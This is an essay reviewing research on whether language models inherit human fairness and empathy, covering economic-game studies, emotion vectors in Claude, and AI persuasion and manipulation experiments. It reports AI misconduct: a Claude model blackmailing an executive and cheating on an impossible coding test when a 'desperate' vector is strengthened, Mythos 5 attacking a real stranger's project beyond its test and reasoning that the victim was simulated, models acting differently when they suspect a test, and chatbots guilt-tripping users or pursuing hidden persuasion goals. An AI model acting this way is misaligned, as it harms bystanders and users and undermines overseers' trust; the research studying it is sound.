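In Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, the models had nothing to gain or lose even in the game. They had to find the fairest way to divide several objects among people who valued them differently. One of the examples has two people and three objects:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Anna | 45 | 20 | 35 |
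| Value to Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

(The names Anna and Ben are added here.) Giving Anna object 3 and Ben object 1 makes them equally satisfied, at 35 each, but Anna would rather have what Ben got. Giving Anna object 1 and Ben object 2 leaves neither envious, with Anna at 45 and Ben at 40. Giving Anna objects 1 and 3 and Ben object 2 produces the highest total, but Anna gets 80 and Ben 40.

On problems like this, people often chose divisions that left everyone equally satisfied. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely did, unless the equal division also left nobody envious. When money was available, people used it to even things out, but most of the models didn't. But when Hosseini and Khanna listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one.

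Part of the difference may be due to the number of possible divisions. If each of six objects can go to any of three people or to nobody, there are 4,096 divisions, and a model answering quickly may never consider the equal one. Its failure to propose an equal division therefore doesn't show that it lacks a preference for equality. It is more telling that models not told to be fair mostly chose the highest total, because an ingrained expectation of fairness ought to affect a division without anyone mentioning it.

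### Newer models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people who had played economic games on the online platform MobLab. It measured how far, on average, a model's answers would have to move to match the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the dictator game, all nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the same score for distance from people, 25.8, so they very probably all gave the same answer every time. That answer was most likely $50, as it was for GPT-4o.

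The models agreed less in other games. As ultimatum responders, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all at a distance of 32.4 from people, which would fit all three accepting offers as low as about $1. The three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Flash were closer to people, at 14 to 24, so they probably held out for more. The models also played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. The Claude models were 57 from people and the GPT-5 models 42 to 43. These distances add up to about 100, as we would expect if one group nearly always cooperated and the other nearly always betrayed. An even split as dictator is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat a partner in another game.

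The models gave uniform answers even though they could describe how people's answers vary. When Huang and colleagues asked them how a whole population would play, Claude Opus 5's average distance across the games fell from 26.7 to 8.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 21.3 to 5.4. When the prompt included a dictator's earlier gifts, the nine proprietary models predicted the next ones with a distance of only 1.6 to 8.6. The prompt cast the model as the player whether or not it included those gifts, so the models could evidently continue a selfish player's pattern after seeing it, but they didn't play selfishly without it.

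### How post-training changes predictions of people

If pretraining teaches a model how people behave and post-training teaches it how an assistant should behave, a base model should predict people better than its post-trained version does. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of open models and 10,050 human decisions. People had haggled over how to divide a shrinking sum, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, negotiated a price, or repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. For each decision, the model received the rules and the history so far, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". They judged the better model in each pair to be the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's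 choices.

| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the first four rows, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons. Some pairs don't count in some rows because neither model predicted well or one seldom gave a usable answer. The base model's lead was often large. In the game where players divide a sum, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. Prompt format doesn't explain this, since base models still won about five times as often as their post-trained counterparts when both received identical text.

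The exceptions matter a lot for fairness because the dictator and ultimatum games are also one-shot. The first offer in the bargaining game is much like an ultimatum, and the post-trained model predicted people's responses to it better in 61 of 93 pairs. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. Post-training may therefore do little harm to a model's ability to predict how people respond to a single offer, but make it worse at predicting what they do after several, when they have had time to build trust or take revenge.

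Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of instead of what they actually do. The usual mathematics of training on ratings shows how that could happen:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

Here τ sets how closely training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model playing dictator gives half 30% of the time and less than half 70% of the time. If raters reward an even split by 1 more than a smaller gift and τ is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of an even split by exp(4), or about 55, so the model gives half 96% of the time. A moderate preference among raters can turn varied behaviour into an almost constant answer, like the $50 in the dictator game.

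But "normative" here can mean either what game theory prescribes or what is kind. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer than the base models' to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. So post-training seems to favour the equilibrium in some games and the kind choice in others, and this result doesn't show that post-training makes models expect more fairness.

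In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduce Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants and covers far more than games. The researchers measured how much probability models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families gave to each response.

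Base models resembled people more closely than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, but the average differences were small. The average standardised difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to take images, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The larger difference for reasoning models does not necessarily support Byrnes's prediction that reinforcement learning erodes copied kindness, because people are often unkind and a model can become less like them without becoming less considerate.

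The gap appeared in every type of experiment, including economic games and choices about risk, where Shapira and colleagues found post-trained models better at one-shot decisions. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that a correlation ignores overconfidence, while surprisal penalizes it. If 60% of people cooperate, a model that gives cooperation a probability of 0.99 has an average surprisal of 2.67 bits, compared with 0.97 for one that gives it 0.6. Both models could still rank the games correctly by how often people cooperate. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also picked the human response less often.

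The loss is not inevitable. Centaur, a model further trained on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people better than it had before that training, even on new tasks, with a standardised difference of 0.28. Post-training moves a model toward the behaviour developers reward, which is usually something other than resembling people.

### Have the models just read about these games?

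Economists have published thousands of papers on the dictator and ultimatum games, so a model might give $50 because it learned from them that fair players do. The MobLab results have been public since 2024, and newer models may describe populations well partly because they were trained on those results.

Memorization is a poor explanation for the base models' success in repeated games, because each decision in those games followed a different history of offers and messages. It might help explain the post-trained models' success in one-shot games, which textbooks cover thoroughly.

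*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) is the largest test on unfamiliar games. It starts from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the other player. Manning and Horton varied the rules to define 883,320 new games, then had 4,500 people play a random 1,500 of them. They also simulated players by instructing GPT-4o to think a certain number of steps ahead. The simulated players gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

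Models can therefore predict people in games they can't have read about, but GPT-4o did this well only with instructions that Manning and Horton chose using human results from a few related games. They tested strategy, not fairness. In an example they give, an instruction to offer between $6 and $9 might match people perfectly when there is $20 to divide, but it makes no sense when there is $5. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" could work for both. A fairness test should likewise change the rules enough that remembering a number from another game doesn't help.

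The punishment study did this to some extent by using unusual stakes and changing prices. The models still punished, but with the abrupt jump at 16:14. Memory of particular experiments can't easily explain that, though memory of a general rule about equal shares could.

### Inherited fairness, recited norm or assistant role

Text has evidently passed on a lot of knowledge about how people respond to one another's offers. Base models predict repeated bargaining well without any training on ratings, and post-trained models can still describe how a population would divide money. If a model's own choices came from the same source, they should vary as people's do and usually show a stronger aversion to getting less than the other player than to getting more. GPT-4o's choices show neither pattern, which suggests that it has learned about human fairness without inheriting it.

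Perhaps the models are reciting a norm of equal shares. This would explain the sudden jump in punishment, the choice of an equal division from a menu, and the lack of preference for equality when nobody mentions fairness. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o would accept $1, since a 99:1 split violates the norm far more than a 16:14 split does.

The role of assistant could explain that too. Developers train assistants to serve other people, so an assistant might give generously, ask for little and defend others whatever it costs. This explanation fits the most results, but the evidence for it isn't strong. The models that punished were different from the one that always accepted $1. Liu and colleagues also gave each simulated observer a persona, so the models weren't playing as themselves. Accepting $1 is also the textbook choice for a responder who cares only about money.

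The last two readings overlap, because raters may well reward an assistant for stating norms. To separate them, researchers could let matched base and post-trained models play these games themselves, instead of predicting what people chose. If the assistant role is responsible, the combination of giving half and accepting $1 should appear only after post-training. Researchers could also ask the post-trained model to decide on a client's behalf. A model that accepts $1 for itself but refuses it for the client would be acting as an assistant, whereas one that accepts it for both is probably repeating the textbook.

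## Recognising distress and being moved by it

A model loses nothing by giving away money in a game, so its response to people's distress may be better evidence of whether it has anything like a social drive. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, working out what another person feels, from *affective empathy*, being moved by it. If text passes on both, a model that recognises suffering should also tend to avoid causing it. But if Byrnes is right, recognising suffering should not by itself hold the model back, and any restraint must come from copied behaviour or from training.

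### Two kinds of empathy in people

The usual example of cognitive empathy without affective empathy is psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and little remorse. In 1996, the psychologist James Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic offenders stories about white lies, double bluffs and similar situations. They explained the characters' motives as well as other offenders did. A year later, Blair's group showed offenders pictures and measured how much they sweated. Those with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. Blair proposed that other people's distress normally inhibits aggression, and that this inhibition is weak in psychopathy.

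As a group, people with psychopathy also seem to be somewhat worse at recognising fear in faces, so the split between recognising distress and being moved by it isn't complete. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders watching films of one hand caressing or hurting another. Areas that respond when people have such experiences themselves were less active in the offenders than in other men. Much of the difference disappeared when the experimenters asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, so the offenders could evidently respond more strongly than they did unprompted.

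### Why a questionnaire can't settle it

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested 11 language models on both kinds of empathy. The larger models did well on most of the cognitive tests. GPT-4o scored 80% on a test of which emotion a situation would cause, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all got perfect scores on a revised version of the stories Blair's group used, although the human comparison groups were children. On a test using pictures of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, compared with 67% for students in Milan.

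The only measure of affective empathy was the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate how often statements about themselves are true. Psychology students averaged about 45. GPT-4o scored 14, the highest of any model, and five models scored 0.

Those zeros are suspicious. The questionnaire has 16 statements, each worth 0 to 4 points, and agreeing with half of them shows a *lack* of empathy. Someone who gives the same answer, *k*, to all 16 therefore scores

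8*k* + 8(4 − *k*) = 32

whatever *k* is. To score 0, a model would have to claim, among other things, that it always gets irritated when someone cries. More probably, these models refused to answer or gave unusable answers, and received no points for them. GPT-4o's 14 is also well below the 32 it would get by answering "never" to everything.

The questionnaire's main problem is that it relies on people to report their own reactions, and better scoring wouldn't fix that. A model's answers may reflect what people write about themselves, or how its developer trained it to talk about feelings. Training a model to answer like a kind person could raise its score to 45 without changing how it treats anyone. The scores also don't establish that models combine high cognitive empathy with low affective empathy, which may, as Williams and Rosman suggest, let them give steady emotional support without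 getting tired.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Instead of relying on self-reports, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, these researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's activity on the stories and calculated

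emotion vector = average activity on that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

Each vector is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states, and it counts as active when the model's current state points that way. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one message, a user felt great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as happy.

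"Loving" seems to reflect a readiness to reply warmly to anyone, rather than compassion for people who are suffering. In a set of 12 messages, it was active just before every reply, including the replies to someone whose dog had died, someone facing eviction, and a parent whose daughter had just taken her first steps. In another set, it rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply every time, even when the user had only learned that honey never spoils.

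The "angry" vector is a more promising candidate. It was active while Claude considered a request to make a game with gambling-like features more engaging for young people on low incomes, and less active once Claude refused. The people at risk weren't in the conversation, so this resembles indignation on someone else's behalf. But the researchers found this example by looking for transcripts where the vector was highly active, and the example doesn't show that the vector's activity helped cause the refusal.

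Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion in nearly unrelated directions, even when neither speaker is Claude. In the set that included the honey message, the emotions active at the end of the user's message hardly predicted those active at the start of the reply (correlation 0.11). In Byrnes's account, by contrast, noticing that Zoe is stressed briefly triggers one's own stress signal.

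### What happens when researchers alter the vectors

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model worked. They first had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, the measure used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win

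1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 77%

of them with "blissful" added, and 15% with "hostile".

The vectors also affected misconduct. In one test, Claude plays a company's AI assistant that is about to be replaced, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version too often recognised that it was a test. In another, Claude has to write code that meets a speed requirement no honest solution can meet, so it must either admit failure or cheat. The changes in the table were 5% of the typical size of the model's internal activity.

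| | Vector weakened | No change | Vector strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The model cheated when "desperate" was strengthened, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Weakening "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. This loosely resembles the low fearfulness psychologists often report in psychopathy.

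These results show that emotion concepts influence what the model does, but they give no sign that a victim's distress holds it back, as the brake Blair proposed would. The "desperate" vector also became much more active when the model read the executive's plea to someone who had found out about the affair. Strengthening that vector makes blackmail more likely, whereas a brake should have made it less likely. However, the researchers altered the vector throughout the test, so they didn't isolate the effect of the plea.

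Strengthening "loving" did not make the model more protective either. One user was frightened because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. The unaltered model put this down to coincidence and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" strengthened, the model gave a warmer reply that was worse for the user, telling them that the paintings were a profound gift.

### What came from pretraining

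Sofroniew and colleagues think Claude largely inherited these emotion concepts from pretraining. The vectors' activity before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. "Empathetic" and "loving" were already highly active in the base model when a user described giving up most human company for the AI. Post-training mainly made emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and ones such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active.

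The two versions also had similar preferences among the 64 activities, except that the post-trained version's preference for harmful tasks was consistently weaker. This fits the idea that the emotion concepts came from text and much of the reluctance to do harm came from later training.

The researchers call what they found *functional emotions*, and they don't claim that Claude feels anything. They found no lasting mood. A grieving person stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A classifier they trained to detect a more persistent emotional state responded to ordinary documents that had little to do with emotion. Claude may instead refer back to earlier text when someone's feelings become relevant.

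### From the user's emotion to the reply

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, studied how a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, processes users' emotions. A classifier using the model's internal activity identified which of ten emotions a passage described 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one using only the words, so much of the information was in the words themselves. While writing a reply, the model gave the emotional parts of the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per word as the rest.

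Replies only partly reflected the emotion in the user's message. On a measure of similarity to that emotion, messages averaged 0.239 and replies 0.125. The drop was largest for fury, whereas gratitude was stronger in replies than in messages.

Bollepally and colleagues define affective empathy as producing a fitting response, which a system could do without being moved. Their measure also doesn't test whether the response fits. A good reply to a furious or bereaved person doesn't sound furious or devastated, so the drop could mean either that the model lost track of the feeling or that it responded sensibly.

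### Knowing that an action is harmful and doing it anyway

Evidence about restraint came from an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model tried to compromise the software project of a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

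Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person, and then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

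Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described continuing as harmful and outside the task. With all 16 additions, the model still continued in every one of 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25.

A result of 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 89%, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. The facts about the person may therefore have prevented up to one attempt in nine, whereas the instruction prevented nearly nine in ten.

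Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued in cases where they said a real person would be harmed. For three of them, the gap mostly disappeared when the question was only whether the person was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued, perhaps partly because it more often suspected the researchers were testing its conduct.

### Disbelief, pressure or a missing drive

Mythos 5 may have doubted, while it was working, that the person was real. But its bad arguments on this question all favoured the conclusion that the person wasn't. In some answers it argued that a responsible test would never have it attack a stranger, so the person must be part of the test. It thus used the knowledge that attacking a stranger is wrong as a reason to go ahead. The model also called the person simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support it. Disbelief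 therefore seems to be partly a result of pursuing the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe it as a form of motivated reasoning. Disbelief also can't explain the many runs in which models went ahead without considering harm at all. Only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm.

They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions let them finish the task, though they call their evidence indirect. The "desperate" vector shows one way pressure can lead to misconduct, but in a different Claude model.

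People with ordinary social drives also hurt others under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they were told were the strongest available electric shocks to a man in another room, many of them visibly upset. The share fell to 40% when he was in the same room and to 30% when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. A later analysis of Milgram's records suggests that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse.

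Continuing under pressure therefore doesn't prove that a drive is missing. Information about the victim made little difference to Mythos 5, which is stronger evidence and is what Byrnes would expect of a system without Sympathy Reward. However, a few lines in a summary are a much weaker reminder of the victim than a man in the room. The instruction had a greater effect, which also suggests that the model's restraint depended more on following orders than on concern for the person.

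However, the lack of an innate drive can't explain why models differ, because no language model has one. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5 held back, it was mainly because the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so its lack of attempts is weak evidence of restraint. Training may have given Opus 5 a restraint that Mythos 5 lacked, but Opus 5 also suspected more often that its conduct was being tested.

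Task pressure, made easier to yield to by convenient disbelief, seems to best explain what Mythos 5 did. The drive view adds a reason why knowing about the harm did so little to deter the model.

### Telling a represented emotion from a restraint

An experiment could separate the two by giving a model a task with a tempting shortcut. In one version the shortcut would hurt someone, and in the other it would only damage a file that nobody needs. Neither version would include a rule against it. The measure would be

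restraint = rate of taking the harmless shortcut − rate of taking the harmful one

A model that represents distress but isn't restrained by it would score about zero, however well it described the victim's feelings. Increasing the value of the shortcut would show how much success the model gives up to avoid causing someone distress.

The researchers would then find the vector for the victim's distress and weaken it. If the distress restrains the model, the model should take the harmful shortcut more often and the harmless one about as often as before. It should still answer correctly when asked how the victim feels, because otherwise the change may only have stopped it from noticing the distress. Altering "loving" and random vectors by the same amount would show whether changing general warmth or simply disrupting the model has the same effect. The researchers would also need to compare runs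 in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't.

Researchers could also ask some copies of the model, just before the shortcut becomes available, whether taking it would hurt anyone. If answering "yes" stops those copies from taking it, the model has a restraint but doesn't reliably apply it while working, much as Meffert's offenders responded more strongly when asked to. If the copies answer "yes" and take the shortcut anyway, a reminder of the harm won't be enough.

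## What the gaps mean for manipulation

Experiments on real people only partly support the worry that a system that understands people's feelings but isn't held back by them would be a natural manipulator. Models can change people's opinions and steer them into bad choices, but the amount of information they supply and the goal someone has given them seem to matter most. Appeals to guilt and fear, the tactics that depend most on knowledge of feelings, add surprisingly little.

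### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives someone relevant facts and sound reasons, and it works only if they hold up when she examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An adviser who shows a client a fund's low fees is using rational persuasion. If he falsely tells her that the offer ends tonight, he is manipulating her, and on this definition he has wronged her even if she doesn't buy.

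### Why people treat chatbots as people

According to one theory, people detect agents too readily because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Mistaking a bush for a predator costs a moment's fright, while mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal. It pays to react whenever

chance of a predator × cost of missing it > chance of no predator × cost of a false alarm

If missing a predator does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm (an invented figure), reacting is worthwhile even when the chance of a predator is one in a thousand. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review this theory and others in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike wording, much as people see a face in an electrical socket. People already did this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot. Freire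 and colleagues think that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. A false alarm is also no longer a minor harm if a company profits from it.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested which cues matter by having 115 people, mostly in their late teens and twenties, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. Half the participants talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and the other half to chatbots that varied in cognitive and affective empathy. The table shows how much the average rating, on a seven-point scale, rose from the lowest to the highest level of each quality.

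| | Seems human | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable effect | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No reliable effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but people trusted it mainly for its competence. They trusted it slightly more when it seemed to understand their feelings, but not when it seemed to share them. A model that can work out what people feel without sharing those feelings may therefore be trusted just as much. But the chats were brief, and warmth also made people feel closer to the chatbot, which could matter more over months.

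### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship or romance, and their owners generally earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to a farewell used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. Companies' design choices probably explain much of the difference, although the apps may also run on different models.

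The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and the researchers chose how the companion answered. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. When the companion said "I exist solely for you" and begged them to stay, they sent only 0.93.

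People's ratings of their own feelings suggest that they stayed for the "one more thing" out of curiosity and answered the pushier lines partly out of anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they continued, though guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Politeness seems to have played a part too. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous to the chatbot. Some offered to come back later even when it pretended to grab them by the arm. They were saying goodbye as they would to a person, although the chatbot had no feelings to hurt, as far as anyone knows.

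### Facts persuade better than psychological tactics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a position, usually with a particular strategy, and measured people's agreement on a 100-point scale. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values moved opinion by less than 8.3 points, as did models told to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

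The models' factual claims were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children got people to donate about 7p more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while Claude Opus 4.6 got people to donate 21p more than the control group.

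These human persuaders presumably had ordinary social drives and a lifetime's experience of other people. In 71% of their political conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, but these approaches worked no better than facts. The models' advantage seems to have come from speed. When the researchers limited AI to the length and pace of a debater's messages, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

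A rapid series of factual claims is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Giving someone relevant and true information is rational persuasion, but an argument that works only because the listener has no time to examine it is more like manipulation, however calm and factual it sounds. The median conversation in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that length, 37 claims works out at one every 23 seconds, which is too fast to check. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (correlation 0.05).

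The models' influence on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers reached again, typically ten months later. By then, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### How much depends on the goal

In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people made imaginary decisions with the help of an AI adviser. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One adviser was neutral and tried to help, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same sort of goal plus a set of psychological tactics. On emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral adviser, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone, and 41.5% with the goal and tactics together. In financial decisions, both manipulative advisers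 shifted about 60% of choices to a harmful option. At least three-quarters of the people who dealt with the manipulative advisers still found them helpful.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in a much larger study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive the person. In policy discussions, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive, yet people changed their views about equally often under both instructions. The tactics did help on some measures in discussions of money and health.

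Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing. Such appeals may put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting.

The effect of the goal also varies between models. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone close to retirement on where to put a pension. Each model had an objective hidden from the user. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations and rated each one from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and encouraging dependence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, although people rank its general abilities alongside theirs.

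Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. When they told it to push for an outcome, such as keeping the user talking, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted. Training can apparently make a model less inclined, or less able, to pressure people in pursuit of a goal.

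The simulated users are a serious weakness. Emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly associated with their giving in, with a correlation of −0.81 between its use and their resistance. The experiments on farewells and on policy suggest that real people are less swayed by it. GPT-4o may give in to guilt when simulating users because people in stories do. If so, it has learned from text an exaggerated idea of how well guilt works, and benchmarks with simulated users will overestimate the effect of crude emotional pressure.

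### Does knowledge without restraint lead to manipulation?

The argument that these gaps make models more likely to manipulate people has two premises: that models know which appeals move people, and that nothing built into them discourages them from using those appeals. There is good evidence for the first. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) examined 517 persuasive texts by models told to use either emotional or rational arguments. In 59% of the texts, the models pointed out that other people already agreed, and in 45.6% they appealed to authority, although nobody had told them to use either technique. Byrnes holds the second premise, and the behaviour of Mythos 5 toward a stranger's software project is some evidence for it.

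The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because a manipulator also needs a reason to manipulate. Roughly,

pull toward manipulation = value of the goal × added chance of success − restraint

If a model has no restraint against manipulating people, even the smallest advantage makes manipulation worthwhile. But if none of its goals depend on changing someone's mind, it has no incentive to manipulate, no matter how much it knows about people.

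People have many such goals without anyone assigning them. In Byrnes's account, the circuit that makes a friend's pain unpleasant also makes an enemy's pain rewarding, and the desire for approval leads people to seek credit and status. A model that lacks this circuit has no innate reason to humiliate a rival or make an ex-partner jealous. Psychopathy is therefore an imperfect comparison, because people with psychopathy may feel little for their victims but still want money, sex and power.

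Models may lack innate spite as well as innate kindness, which makes the missing social drives less alarming, but they can copy spite from text as easily as kindness. Human writing contains many con artists and jealous lovers, and the Claude model that blackmailed an executive in a test did not need an innate hatred of him to do it. Manipulation is also useful for many ordinary goals. An assistant that has to sell subscriptions or get a plan approved will do better if people say yes, whether or not it dislikes them.

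The experiments fit the view that the goal matters more than the tactics. Sabour's neutral advisers moved 28% of emotional decisions to the best option, so AI advice can help people as well as harm them. But the experiments varied the goal and the tactics, and none held the goal constant while varying how much the model cared about the person, so they can't show whether a social drive would have made the manipulative advisers behave better. A model without a social drive probably depends more on whoever sets its goal and on any restraint its developer trained into it.

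### Models that go along with others

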